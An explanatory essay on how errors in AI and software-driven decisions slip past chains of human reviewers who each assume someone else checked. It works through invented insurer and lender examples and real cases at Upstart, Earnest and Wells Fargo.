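# Assumed verification in AI decisions under human review, and what named output reviewers can do

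## What human review of an AI output is, and how a check comes to be assumed

Many organisations that use AI models require a person to see or approve a model's output before it takes effect. For example, a clerk reads a score before a payment goes out, or a doctor reads a suggested diagnosis before treating anyone. This arrangement is usually called "human in the loop". Often several people handle an output before it takes effect, and an error can still get past all of them. Assumed verification is the state in which each party acts on an output because it believes another party has checked it, when none of them has.

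In an invented example, an insurer uses a model to estimate the cost of repairing damaged cars. A supplier sells the insurer a price list for parts and labour. A developer builds the model on that list. A validator, who is independent of the developers and tests models before and during their use, tries it on last year's claims and passes it. A claims handler sees each estimate and approves the payment, and a manager reads a monthly count of approved claims.

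In June the supplier starts quoting prices without the 20% sales tax and mentions the change in a covering note. The model then estimates a 1,200 repair at 1,000, and every policyholder gets too little. The supplier assumes that the developer reads the notes. The developer assumes that the validator would notice a shift in the numbers, but the validator's next test isn't until winter. The handler knows that the model passed validation and sees nothing odd about 1,000 for a door and a bumper. The manager sees that a handler approved every payment. No one has compared an estimate with a bill, even though everyone in the chain has been honest and has kept working.

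### Four things that people call checking

Somebody had checked the model by July, but "checked" can mean any of four activities, which find different errors.

| Activity | What the checker looks at | Result at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | Its performance on a set of past cases | A pass, on prices that included tax |
| Checking the inputs | The data that go into the model | Not done; it would have shown the missing tax |
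| Checking one output | A single estimate and the file behind it | Done daily; 1,000 looks plausible |
| Checking results over time | Many estimates and the bills that followed | Not done; bills run 20% above estimates |

Case review means checking one decision at a time. Pooled review means comparing many outputs with what later happened, to find errors that no single case shows. An output reviewer is the person assigned to check what a model produces in use, by either method, as distinct from whoever built or approved the model. Case review suits errors that are visible in a single file, such as a photograph of the wrong car. It is poor at catching the missing tax, because repair costs vary by far more than 20% and the handler has no bill to compare with the estimate. Pooled review would reveal the missing tax within weeks, but only if someone keeps the estimates and matches them with the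 bills.

People given an oversight task seem to default to case review. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked small groups of experts in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or under 15 seconds an answer. Many went through every test one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. The groups' discussions of what they needed produced four requirements, including a clear understanding of their role, responsibilities and tasks. The workshops were meant to inform interface design and did not measure how many errors people caught, so "ineffective" is the participants' own judgment.

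Validators can test different properties of a model. If the model gives probabilities, a validator can test its calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 5% of the loans given a 5% default risk default. A validator can also test ranking power, the model's ability to put riskier cases above safer ones, which can be good even when calibration is poor. Similarly, the insurer's estimates after June are all too low but still put expensive repairs above cheap ones. A manager who hears that a model "performed well" may take a result about ranking as evidence that the numbers themselves are accurate.

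So a person can do one of these checks while colleagues believe he did another. The manager takes the handler's approval as a check on the amount, and the handler takes the validator's pass as a check on today's prices. The mistake is hard to spot because a real check did take place in each case. It would help to ask which check someone made, on what data and on what date.

A check is independent if the checker has not seen the first checker's answer and, ideally, uses a different source of evidence. A second handler who used the same price list would make the same error, however carefully she worked.

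### Why people suppose that somebody else has checked

Part of the explanation comes from experiments on emergencies. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom, then played them a recording of another participant apparently having a seizure. Only one microphone worked at a time, so no listener could know what the others were doing. Of the students who believed they alone could hear, 85% went for help before the recording ended. The share fell to 62% among those who believed one other person was listening, and to 31% among those who believed four others were.

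Darley and Latané explained the drop by diffusion of responsibility, the weakening of each person's sense of duty to act when others could act too. They added that an onlooker who cannot observe the others, much like a reviewer in a chain, can tell himself that "somebody else must be doing something". The students who stayed in their rooms did not seem indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Students in the larger groups also said afterwards that the presence of others had not affected what they did. If that holds for reviewers, asking them whether they rely on one another will tell us little about whether they do.

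If each of *n* listeners acts independently with probability *P*, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. With the shares above, this chance is 0.85 for a single listener, about 0.86 for two and about 0.84 for five. By the end of the recording, five listeners would have protected the victim about as well as one, with their greater number only making up for each one's lower chance of acting. In the first minute, they would have done considerably worse than one, by Darley and Latané's own calculation.

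The groups were small (13, 26 and 13 students). A larger limitation is that the students could hear the emergency, whereas someone has to look for an error in a model's output to notice it. The experiment is therefore more direct evidence about reporting a known problem than about searching for an unknown one.

Searching takes effort, and people also make less effort in groups. Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, had men shout as loudly as they could while wearing blindfolds and headphones that hid what the others were doing. The men reached 82% of their solo intensity when they wrongly believed one other person was shouting with them, and 74% when they wrongly believed five others were. This drop in individual effort on a task whose result is shared is called social loafing.

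One explanation Latané and colleagues offered is that nobody can pick out one person's voice in a group's noise, so that person gets neither credit nor blame. They expected people to keep up their effort if each contribution were identifiable, though these experiments did not test that. Shouting is very different from reading a claims file, but they also cite a closer case, in which people judging poems and editorials reported less mental effort when they were among other unidentified evaluators than when they alone were responsible.

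A machine can take the place of the other person. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, in place of one's own check. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flying task, some with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The students with the aid knew that it could err and that their instruments could not. When the aid failed to announce six events, these students missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students who had no aid. When it gave wrong directives on six other occasions, they followed an average of 3.92. Skitka calls the missed events omission errors and the wrongly followed directives commission errors.

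Over all 100 events, the students with the aid still did better than those without it, with about 89 correct responses compared with 84, so taking the aid away would have been a poor remedy. The most telling result for assumed verification comes from a questionnaire given after the task. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (*r* = .44) and commission errors (*r* = .66). These are correlations among 39 people, and students who had relied on the aid may simply have said so. Still, they fit the idea that students assumed a check had been completed when the aid reported nothing.

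*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it, though they may reduce it. In a follow-up, Skitka found that students who had learned about the two kinds of error followed fewer wrong directives, but having a second crew member made no difference.

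### Two failures that resemble assumed verification

From the outside, an output that nobody checked looks much like one that somebody checked badly. The handler might compare an estimate with the photographs and miss a bent axle, or she might know the estimate is hers to check and press "approve" without opening the file. The missing tax was a different case, because she did her own part properly and assumed that checking the price list was someone else's job.

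The failures can overlap, since a person may skip the file because she trusts an earlier check. They differ in what each person did and what each believed about the other people. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" for a related reason. They argue that it hides several different mechanisms, and that the favoured responses, training and new procedures, do not address all of them.

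The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If nobody knew it was their job to compare estimates with bills, assigning the job to someone may be enough. A reviewer who looked and erred needs better evidence or more skill, and one who clicks through hundreds of files a day probably needs fewer files. Naming a reviewer who then doesn't look could make matters worse, because everyone else has more reason to assume that the check took place. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes people who defer to automation under pressure as "a single point of failure disguised as a dual-verification system".

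### Who gets the blame

After the harm occurs, the same chain makes it hard to say who was at fault. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson called this the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is difficult to assign moral responsibility to any of them. This difficulty can also make harm more likely, because people who expect to escape blame, or to be blamed whatever they do, have less reason to take care.

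Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects some of the excuses people can give when many hands are involved, such as "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If that excuse clears one person, it clears all the others too, and no one is responsible. For Thompson, ignorance is an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and an executive can be responsible for a mistake she did not foresee if mistakes of that kind were probable. By this standard, the insurer's manager is not excused merely because nobody told her about the tax, since suppliers often change their price lists.

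Blame can also fall too easily on one person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure without having had real control over it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They shut off pumps that they should have left running, and newspapers attributed the accident to human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the coverage left out the designers and managers who had decided what the operators could see.

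Another of Htin's examples is less clear-cut. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. As Htin recounts, Uber settled with the victim's family and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver had been streaming a television show, but Htin argues that attention predictably fails when people passively watch a system that is nearly always right. That moves some of the blame to Uber, but it does not show that the driver had no control.

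Assigning review fairly therefore requires considering what the reviewer could do. Faas and colleagues cite four conditions from earlier work by Sterz and others. An overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over her own conduct (she is not exhausted, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly. The claims handler could stop any payment, but she lacked the knowledge. Banking supervisors use a related term, "effective challenge", for critical review by people with the competence, independence and influence to change a model.

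Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that a person in the loop can serve many different roles, and they want policymakers to regulate the whole arrangement of person and machine instead of "carelessly placing a human in the loop". Thompson proposes named overseers who watch an organisation's structure and answer for failing to correct it, which he concedes means "more hands— but with more precisely defined responsibilities". The overseers must be independent and knowledgeable, but he admits that these requirements conflict, because much of the useful knowledge comes from working closely with the people under review.

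Organisations often record such assignments in an accountability chart, or RACI, which shows who is responsible for doing each task (R), who is accountable for the result (A), who is consulted (C) and who is informed (I). At the insurer, the task of comparing estimates with bills would have had no letter beside it.

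## A loan-approval model whose risk estimates are too low

Errors in a lending model take longer to appear than the insurer's missing tax and are harder to recognise. A year after approval, a borrower has either repaid or defaulted, and neither outcome is enough to tell whether a predicted risk of 4% was right. The lender and all the numbers in the following example are invented.

The lender makes one-year loans, all of the same size. It earns $500 on a loan that is repaid and loses $4,500 on a default. If an applicant's chance of default is *p*, the expected profit on the loan is 500(1 − *p*) − 4,500*p* = 500 − 5,000*p*, which is zero when *p* is 10%. A model predicts each applicant's chance of default, and the lender approves everyone whose predicted chance is 10% or lower. A loan officer reads and signs each approved file before any money goes out.

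In one year, 10,000 people apply. The model's predictions average 3% for 6,000 of them and 7.5% for another 2,000. The lender declines the last 2,000, whose predictions are above 10%. Every applicant's true risk is twice the prediction, but no one at the lender knows this.

| | 6,000 loans, predicted 3% | 2,000 loans, predicted 7.5% | All 8,000 loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 6% | 15% | 8.25% |
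| Defaults forecast | 180 | 150 | 330 |
| Defaults incurred | 360 | 300 | 660 |
| Profit forecast | $2.1m | $250,000 | $2.35m |
| Profit earned | $1.2m | −$500,000 | $0.7m |

The lender still makes money, which makes the error easier to miss. Profit is $1.65m below forecast, but bad decisions account for only part of that. A lender that knew the true risks would have approved only people with a prediction of 5% or less. If, for simplicity, that cutoff falls between the two groups, the lender would have made only the 6,000 safer loans and earned $1.2m. The 2,000 wrong approvals therefore cost it $500,000, and the remaining $1.15m is forecast profit that it would not have earned even with correct estimates. The error also harms borrowers, since 300 people default on loans that a lender with a correct model would have refused.

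It follows that three-quarters of the approvals were right, even though the number on every file was wrong.

### How each party comes to pass the model

A supplier built the model and set its default probabilities using data on other lenders' customers, most of whom had steady salaries. This lender's applicants have less regular incomes and default twice as often at the same score. The lender's developer knew this, so in the first version of the model he doubled every probability as a last step. He accidentally left that step out of the second version, which is now in use.

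The supplier tested the probabilities, and they were accurate for the borrowers in the test. But it could not establish that they would also be accurate for this lender's applicants. *Calibration of Machine Learning Classifiers for Probability of Default Modelling* (2017) treats this as a separate part of evaluating a model, called stability, meaning how similar the population a rating system was built on is to the population it now rates. Estimates can also become inaccurate as time passes. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, used millions of records of US mortgages that began between 2004 and 2016. They found that both logistic regression, the traditional method in consumer credit, and machine-learning methods can be very inaccurate on loans from outside the period used to build them.

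The developer tests the second version before release, but he tests its ranking power. The usual measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". To calculate it, he pairs every borrower who defaulted with every borrower who repaid. A pair is concordant if the model gave the defaulter the higher risk, discordant if it gave the defaulter the lower risk, and tied if it gave both the same. With *C*, *D* and *T* for the numbers of such pairs, *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) gives the formula as

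AUC = (*C* + ½*T*) / (*C* + *D* + *T*).

A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a useless one has an AUC of 0.5. Halving every prediction does not change the order of any pair, so the first and second versions have the same AUC on the same borrowers. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) contains a short proof that any rescaling that keeps the predictions in the same order leaves the AUC unchanged.

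The lender's own loans show how little the AUC would help even after the defaults come in. Suppose the model gives only two predictions, 3% and 7.5%. Of the 660 defaulters, 300 are in the riskier group, and of the 7,340 people who repay, 5,640 are in the safer one. That makes 1,692,000 concordant pairs, 612,000 discordant pairs and 2,540,400 ties, for an AUC of 0.61. If the predictions had been right and only 330 people had defaulted, the AUC would also have been 0.61. (The figure is low because two predictions cannot separate people finely.)

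The developer has a fair reason for caring about ranking. According to *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling*, lenders and regulators give it priority because a customer's rank decides the rating class, which drives interest rates and fees. The same work notes that the AUC measures how well a model separates its predictions, "but not by how much". This lender approves people by comparing a probability with 10%, so it also needs the probabilities themselves to be accurate. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes an extreme case, a model that returns slightly under 50% for everyone who will turn out negative and slightly over 50% for everyone who will turn out positive. That model ranks people perfectly, but if this lender used it, every prediction would be far above 10% and nobody would get a loan.

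Supervisors have long known about the difference. "Checking discriminatory power and checking calibration are different tasks", according to the Basel Committee's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005), a collection of technical papers from an international body of banking supervisors. ("Discriminatory power" means ranking power.) The papers carry their authors' views and are not official guidance. They also describe calibration as harder to validate, which may be one reason people skip it. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites a review in which 63% of models had a report of their ranking power and only 36% had one of their calibration. These figures come from a medical setting, and the shares for credit models may differ.

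The lender's validator checked the first version's calibration by comparing its predictions with the defaults that followed. The two agreed, and she correctly approved the model. Her approval is on file under the model's name with no version number, and colleagues who look it up take it to cover the model now in use.

The loan officer then opens a file with payslips, existing debts, a repayment history and a predicted default risk of 7.5%. He can notice a forged payslip or a debt that the applicant left out, but not that the 7.5% should be 15%, because calibration is a property of a group of predictions and he is looking at one applicant. For twenty such applicants, the model's estimate implies one or two defaults and the true rate implies three, but the files look the same either way, and nobody has defaulted when he signs. More time per file or more skill at reading files would not help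 him notice the error.

Compliance staff then check that a person signed every approval. They find 8,000 signatures for 8,000 loans, which shows that the officers followed the procedure but not that the model's predictions are right.

The defaults reach the collections department about a year after the approvals. Its staff are the first people at the lender who could see the problem, but their job is to recover money. They have never seen the forecast of 330 defaults, so 660 defaults among 8,000 loans looks to them like just a heavy workload. An accountability chart for this lender would need to assign someone to compare the two numbers.

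### What a pooled review can see

Suppose somebody does compare the predicted and actual defaults. If the predictions were right and borrowers defaulted independently of one another, the number of defaults would have a mean of 330 and a variance of 6,000 × 0.03 × 0.97 + 2,000 × 0.075 × 0.925, or about 313, which gives a standard deviation of 17.7. The excess of 330 defaults is more than 18 standard deviations, which chance alone would essentially never produce.

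A loan officer who approved 40 of these loans, 30 from the safer group and 10 from the riskier one, could not tell whether the model was wrong even if he kept a careful tally of his own loans. The model forecasts 1.65 defaults for him, with a standard deviation of 1.25, and he gets 3.3 on average, an excess of about 1.3 standard deviations. Even with a correct model, he would have a 23% chance of three or more defaults. With the faulty one, he has a 35% chance of two or fewer, which would look like a normal year.

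The excess grows in proportion to the number of loans, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number, so the lender can find the error with far fewer than 8,000 loans. At about 125 loans, the average excess reaches 2.33 standard deviations, a common threshold for raising an alarm. Three officers who pooled their tallies would have almost enough loans to reach it.

All of this depends heavily on the assumption that defaults are independent. They are correlated, because borrowers lose their jobs in the same recessions. The Basel Committee's studies describe the lender's comparison as a binomial test, in which the tester starts from the hypothesis that the predicted risk is right and rejects it if defaults reach a critical number. The studies also calculate how that number changes when defaults are correlated. In their model, the value of each borrower's assets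 depends partly on a factor common to all borrowers, and the "asset correlation" measures how strongly. The results below are for 1,000 loans with a predicted risk of 5% and a test meant to raise a false alarm no more than 1% of the time.

| Asset correlation | Defaults needed to reject the prediction |
|---|---|
| 0% (independent) | 68 |
| 5% | 128 |
| 10% | 172 |

If the true risk were 10%, double the prediction, about 100 of the 1,000 borrowers would default. That is well above the threshold for independent defaults but below the threshold for defaults with a 5% correlation.

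Applying the same model to the constructed lender at a 5% asset correlation raises its threshold from about 370 defaults to more than 800. A perfectly calibrated model would then produce 660 or more defaults in about one year out of 25, which is still unusual but far less extreme than 18 standard deviations. Even splitting the loans by group wouldn't show whether a bad year or the missing step caused the defaults, because either would roughly double the default rate in both groups.

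A pooled review of one year's loans can therefore show that either the model or the year was bad, but not which. The Basel Committee's studies suggest treating the simple binomial test as an early warning, so that a rejection leads to a closer inspection of the rating system but has no immediate consequences for its approval. They also recommend benchmarking, or comparing a lender's estimates with results from other sources. Here the reviewer could find out whether defaults on similar loans doubled at other lenders that year. If they didn't, the economy is a poor explanation, and she would have good reason to ask what changed between the first version and the second. She needs the authority to get an answer, and ideally to pause approvals between 5% and 10% while she waits for it.

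Something like this happened at Upstart, a US company whose AI model prices loans that banks and investors fund. In *Update on Upstart's Credit Performance and Funding Model*, its chief executive, Girouard (2022), reported that the model separated low-risk from high-risk borrowers with five times the precision of a standard credit score. He also said that investors who had bought the riskier loans could expect five quarterly batches to fall short of their target returns and twelve to beat them. He pointed out that the economy can move the default rates of all loans up or down together, and that default rates had risen for most types of loan when government stimulus ended in late 2021.

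His explanation is plausible, and it fits the pattern of a model that ranks borrowers well while the overall level of risk shifts. But the company was describing its own model, on the same day it announced an expected fall in revenue. Its figures compare returns with a target. Returns depend on the price of the loan as well as on defaults, so the figures do not measure calibration directly. An investor could not have worked out from them how much of the shortfall came from the economy and how much from the model.

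### Estimates that are too high

The developer could have made the opposite mistake and left every prediction at twice the true risk. An applicant with a true risk of 7% would then get a prediction of 14%, and the lender would decline her, giving up an expected profit of $150. Nobody would learn of the error from her case, because she would have no loan to repay or default on.

The people the lender approved would still provide some evidence of the error, because they would default half as often as forecast. A pooled review could detect this if someone looked into why defaults were lower than expected. The binomial test in the Basel Committee's studies is not designed to detect it, because it checks only whether the model underestimates risk. That makes sense for supervisors, who worry about banks holding too little capital. If the model overstated risk only for people it placed above 10%,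 the approved loans would contain no sign of the error.

When a model's risk estimates are too high, the first sign may be a drop in lending. In the third quarter of 2025, Upstart's model became stricter after detecting signs of economic stress. The share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6%, although applications were at their highest in more than three years, American Banker (2025) reported in *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals*. Upstart's loans totaled about $2.9 billion, below the $3.3 billion analysts expected. Girouard said the model had been "overreacting", and the company's chief technology officer attributed the swing partly to outside conditions and partly to the model's design and sampling variance.

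Outsiders noticed because they could compare loan volume with a forecast. The volume figures don't show which applicants the model wrongly turned away, or how many. Girouard told investors that overreacting was in some sense better than underreacting, because the model had gone back to normal. That is a lender's view, and an applicant who missed out on a loan in the meantime might weigh the two errors differently.

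A lender can pay for the missing evidence by approving some applicants it would normally reject. The hypothetical lender could approve a random 100 of the applicants with a predicted risk of 15% and record the outcomes. If the predictions are right, it should expect to lose an average of $250 per loan, or $25,000 in total. If the true risk is 7.5%, it should expect seven or eight defaults instead of fifteen, and a small profit. One such sample would be suggestive at best, for the same reasons that the officer could learn so little from 40 loans, but the lender could repeat it every year.

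### A lender whose model testing a regulator faulted

Earnest Operations is a US company that makes and refinances student loans. In July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) that the company would pay the state $2.5 million and change how it governs its models. The office's legal agreement with Earnest, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, details the allegations. Earnest settled while denying all of them, so what follows is the state's account.

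The main allegation about testing is that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact, meaning whether they disadvantaged some groups of applicants, such as racial groups, more than others. Until September 2017, one model for refinancing student loans included the average default rate of the applicant's college. According to the Attorney General, this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than white ones. That model began as a scorecard whose variables and weights people had chosen, so this part of the case does not concern machine learning.

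Several other allegations concern checks that Earnest's written policies required but that were allegedly not carried out. One policy required a senior credit officer or a credit committee to approve any exception to a model's recommendation. The Attorney General alleges that until 2018 underwriters instead overrode the models at their own discretion, on both approvals and prices, and had no set practice for recording why. Another policy required the compliance officer to receive a certification that each new underwriting criterion met the company's fair-lending policy. The Attorney General alleges that the officer "never received any such written certification from any Earnest employee".

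When a system that generated reasons for declining applicants failed to produce a specific one, the application went to an employee, who had to determine why the model had declined it. The Attorney General also alleges that these employees had no insight into the model's reasons. Although they were part of the process, they could not see the answer in the file, just as the constructed lender's officer could not see a doubled risk.

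The missing certifications come closest to assumed verification. Someone who knew of the policy could reasonably have assumed that compliance had cleared each criterion. But the agreement doesn't record what anyone at Earnest believed, and a compliance officer who receives no certifications for years might well notice. The facts are also consistent with everyone at the company knowing that the policy wasn't followed.

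The agreement also doesn't address calibration. It contains no comparison of predicted and actual defaults, and no claim that Earnest lost money on its loans. The alleged harm could have occurred even if Earnest's predictions were accurate on average, because disparate impact is separate from calibration and needs its own test. The case is therefore evidence that a regulator will fault a lender for leaving out a test, but it is not a real example of the constructed lender's error.

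Some of the remedies would nevertheless have helped the constructed lender. Earnest must appoint a chairperson responsible for an oversight team's work, including its fair-lending tests, model inventories and data. It must also designate a "steward" with similar duties for its automatic rejection rules. Earnest must record in the inventory when each model was in use and its test results, which would have exposed an approval that belonged to an earlier version. Updating a model may also trigger a new round of fair-lending tests.

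Earnest must also keep the model's prediction for every application, what the company did with it, and the default history of each loan that it approved and the applicant accepted. A pooled review of calibration could use these records, though they can't show whether declined applicants would have defaulted. The agreement requires Earnest to test for fair lending every year, but it does not expressly require anyone to compare the predictions with the defaults. A chairperson could carry out every listed duty and still not find out that the risk estimates were half what they should be. Wells Fargo's loan-modification software is a more fully documented case of a credit tool whose wrong calculations did reach customers.

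## Wells Fargo's loan-modification tool, 2010 to 2018

In 2009, after the financial crisis, the US Treasury started the Home Affordable Modification Program (HAMP) to help people who had fallen behind on their mortgages keep their homes. A modification changes the terms of a loan so that the borrower can afford the payments. The Treasury paid mortgage servicers, the companies that collect the payments, $1,000 for each permanent modification and required them to follow its rules on who qualified. Wells Fargo applied those rules with its own software. From 2010 to 2018, the software overstated lawyers' fees when calculating whether borrowers qualified, so the bank turned away some borrowers it should have accepted.

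One of these borrowers, Alicia Hernandez, defaulted on the mortgage on her New Jersey condominium in 2012 or 2013. Wells Fargo refused her a trial modification and foreclosed in 2015. In 2018 it told her by letter that it had refused her because of a miscalculation, and enclosed about $15,000. Alsup (2022), the judge in the main lawsuit over the error, gives this account in *Order Granting Final Approval of Supplemental Class Action Settlement*.

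### What the tool calculated

The tool applied fixed formulas to figures such as the borrower's income and did not use machine learning. Borrowers in a second lawsuit describe the central test in their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2021). A servicer had to calculate the loan's net present value, meaning its future payments and costs converted into today's money, both with and without a modification. If the loan was worth more with the modification, the servicer had to offer the borrower a trial plan. If the borrower completed the trial, the servicer had to make the modification permanent.

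The bank's lawyers charge fees once a foreclosure begins, and HAMP let the bank count those fees only up to a limit. If the fees are *F* and the limit is *M*, the bank should count the smaller of the two. According to Alsup's summary, the plaintiffs in the main lawsuit allege that the tool added *F* and *M* instead. That would make the fee too high by the larger of the two. In these invented examples, the limit is $3,000.

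| Fees incurred | Fee that should count | Fee the tool would use | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| $3,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| $4,500 | $3,000 | $7,500 | $4,500 |

Overstating the fee by a few thousand dollars would change the result only for borrowers who narrowly qualified. Suppose, as a simplification, that each extra dollar of fees makes a modification worth a dollar less. If a modification would add $2,000 to a loan's value with the correct fee, a $3,000 overstatement would turn that gain into a $1,000 loss, and the bank would refuse. If it would add $20,000, the borrower would still get the modification. Wrong fees in many files could therefore lead to wrong decisions in only a few.

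Borrowers had little chance of noticing the error. The bank later reported that it never charged them the inflated fees, so the wrong figure would not have appeared on any bill.

### What the bank knew, and how many people it found

The fullest official account is the *Consent Order* (2022) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. The CFPB found that Wells Fargo learned of the fee problem in late 2013, reviewed it and concluded that it had not affected borrowers' ability to get modifications. The bank also tried to correct the calculation, but in March 2018 it determined that the correction had not worked and that it was still failing to offer modifications to some borrowers.

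Wells Fargo told investors about the error in August 2018, in a quarterly filing that the *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* quotes. It said it had miscalculated lawyers' fees and wrongly denied modifications to about 625 customers before correcting the error in October 2015. In November 2018 it reported that a wider review had found related errors in the maximum fees allowed, which continued until the bank introduced new controls at the end of April 2018. The two filings are compatible with the CFPB's account if the 2015 correction fixed only part of the problem.

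The number of people affected kept growing.

| Date | Source of the count | Borrowers affected | Of whom the bank foreclosed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Bank's filing | about 625 | about 400 |
| November 2018 | Bank's filing | about 870 | about 545 |
| October 2020 | First class settlement | foreclosures only | 505 |
| By December 2020 | Further borrowers the bank identified | foreclosures only | 741 |
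| December 2022 | CFPB order | about 3,200 accounts | no separate figure |

The rows use different measures. The main lawsuit covered only people whose homes Wells Fargo had sold in foreclosure, while the CFPB counted every account with a wrong outcome. Even so, the two settlement groups total 1,246 foreclosures, more than twice the number the bank had reported in November 2018.

The first settlement was $18.5 million for 505 people. Shortly after Alsup approved it, the bank identified the other 741, and he told the two sides to negotiate a supplemental settlement, which came to $21.86 million for 740 people after one opted out. Both settlements used the same formula, which brought a borrower's total compensation up to 38% of her unpaid loan balance, less 5% for every six months she had been behind. The plaintiffs' expert had estimated the first group's economic losses at up to $50 million,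 so the first settlement recovered about 37% of the maximum.

Borrowers outside the main lawsuit, including some who had sold their homes for less than they owed, settled separately for $12 million, according to *Wells Fargo Mortgage Modification “Glitch” Litigation*, a web page by Keller Rohrback, one of their law firms. The CFPB put the bank's own compensation for the fee error at about $77.2 million.

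Apart from the error in fees, the bank's software also miscalculated escrow, the money a servicer collects for property taxes and insurance. According to the *Consent Order for a Civil Money Penalty* (2016) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, a loan-decision tool got escrow wrong in 76,720 accounts between March 2013 and October 2014. The amounts were too high in 29% of the loans and too low in 67%, but the error led to only about 184 wrong refusals, or roughly one for every 417 accounts. A reviewer looking for wrong escrow figures would have found them far more easily than one looking for wrong decisions.

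### Who was in a position to check

At least six parties stood between the fee formula and the borrowers, or had some duty to oversee the people who did.

| Party | Its part | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of the tool | Turn HAMP's rules into formulas | The formulas overstated the fee |
| Front-line staff | Handle applications and tell borrowers the result | They passed on refusals that were wrong |
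| Bank's compliance committee | Monitor compliance with the OCC's 2011 order | The error continued |
| Parent company's audit committee | Oversee compliance for the board | The error continued |
| OCC | Supervise the bank under its 2011 and 2015 orders | It found the 2015 requirements met |
| Monitor of the national mortgage settlement | Have samples of refusals tested | The bank passed in the quarters described below |

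The public record contains little about the developers and slightly more about front-line staff, from the plaintiffs' side. *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (Schrag, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2019) describes a California borrower, Debora Granja, who spoke to a different employee each time she called. It alleges that staff at first told her she would easily qualify and then, around 2012, told her she did not. If that is accurate, the tool's result contradicted what the employees expected, and somebody could have asked why, though an employee who saw only the refusal could not have answered.

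The two committees were further from the calculation. Schrag and colleagues write that Wells Fargo assured the Federal Reserve that its chief operational risk officer was giving both committees the test results they needed for oversight. Such a committee depends on what the tests cover. If no test recomputes the fee, its members can read every report carefully and still believe the tool works.

The OCC first found problems in the bank's mortgage servicing in 2011, and the bank agreed to a plan that included complying with HAMP. In June 2015 the OCC found that the bank had not met its obligations and barred it from expanding its servicing business. According to Schrag and colleagues, one of the bank's failures was that it had not kept up its testing for compliance with HAMP.

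In May 2016 the OCC fined the bank $70 million, partly for the escrow error, and ended both orders. It had found that the bank met all the requirements of the 2015 order as of August 31, 2015. The OCC (2016) announced that ending the orders also lifted the limits on the bank's business. By the bank's own dates, the first fee error was still in the tool on August 31, 2015, and related errors remained for almost two years after the orders ended. The penalty order does not mention the first fee error or the related ones. Finding that a bank now has a testing programme does not establish that the programme tests the right number.

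### What the monitor's team tested

The team monitoring a 2012 national mortgage settlement came closest to testing for this error. Several large servicers, including Wells Fargo, had reached the settlement with the federal government and many states over their mortgage practices. The monitor, Joseph Smith, had to report to the court on whether Wells Fargo met a list of measures. The bank would fail one of these measures if more than 5% of a sample of its modification refusals were incorrect.

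*Monitor's Report Regarding Compliance by Defendants Wells Fargo & Company* (Smith, 2015) describes three levels of testing. An internal review group at the bank, separate from the servicing business, tested a random sample. RSM US, an accounting firm, re-tested part of that sample, and BDO Consulting re-tested part of what RSM had tested. Smith relied on both firms' reports. In each of the first two quarters of 2015, the internal group tested 493 refusals. RSM re-tested 312 of them for the first quarter and 299 for the second, and the bank passed both times.

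It had also passed in late 2012, according to the monitor's *Compliance Scorecard*. RSM, then called McGladrey, spent about 6,850 hours over six months on the first 20 measures. By the CFPB's dates, the fee formulas were wrong in all three quarters.

Whether the testers could have found the error depends on where they got the fee. For each refusal, they had to answer a set list of questions: whether staff had entered anything into the decision tool wrongly or against company policy, whether the income calculation was inaccurate, and whether the loan's net present value was positive. If the tool added the borrower's $1,000 of fees to the $3,000 limit, as the plaintiffs allege, both inputs were correct. A tester who reran the tool on them would get the same $4,000 fee and the same refusal.

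A broader question on the list was whether the bank had evaluated eligibility inaccurately under HAMP or other applicable rules. To answer it fully, a tester would have had to take the fee from the lawyers' invoice, look up the limit in the rules and redo the calculation outside the tool. He would have got $1,000 and seen the mistake at once. Smith's report does not describe how the testers answered this question. But a team that recomputed fees this way for hundreds of files would very likely have noticed the mistake, so the testers probably relied on the tool's figure or on the bank's version of the rule.

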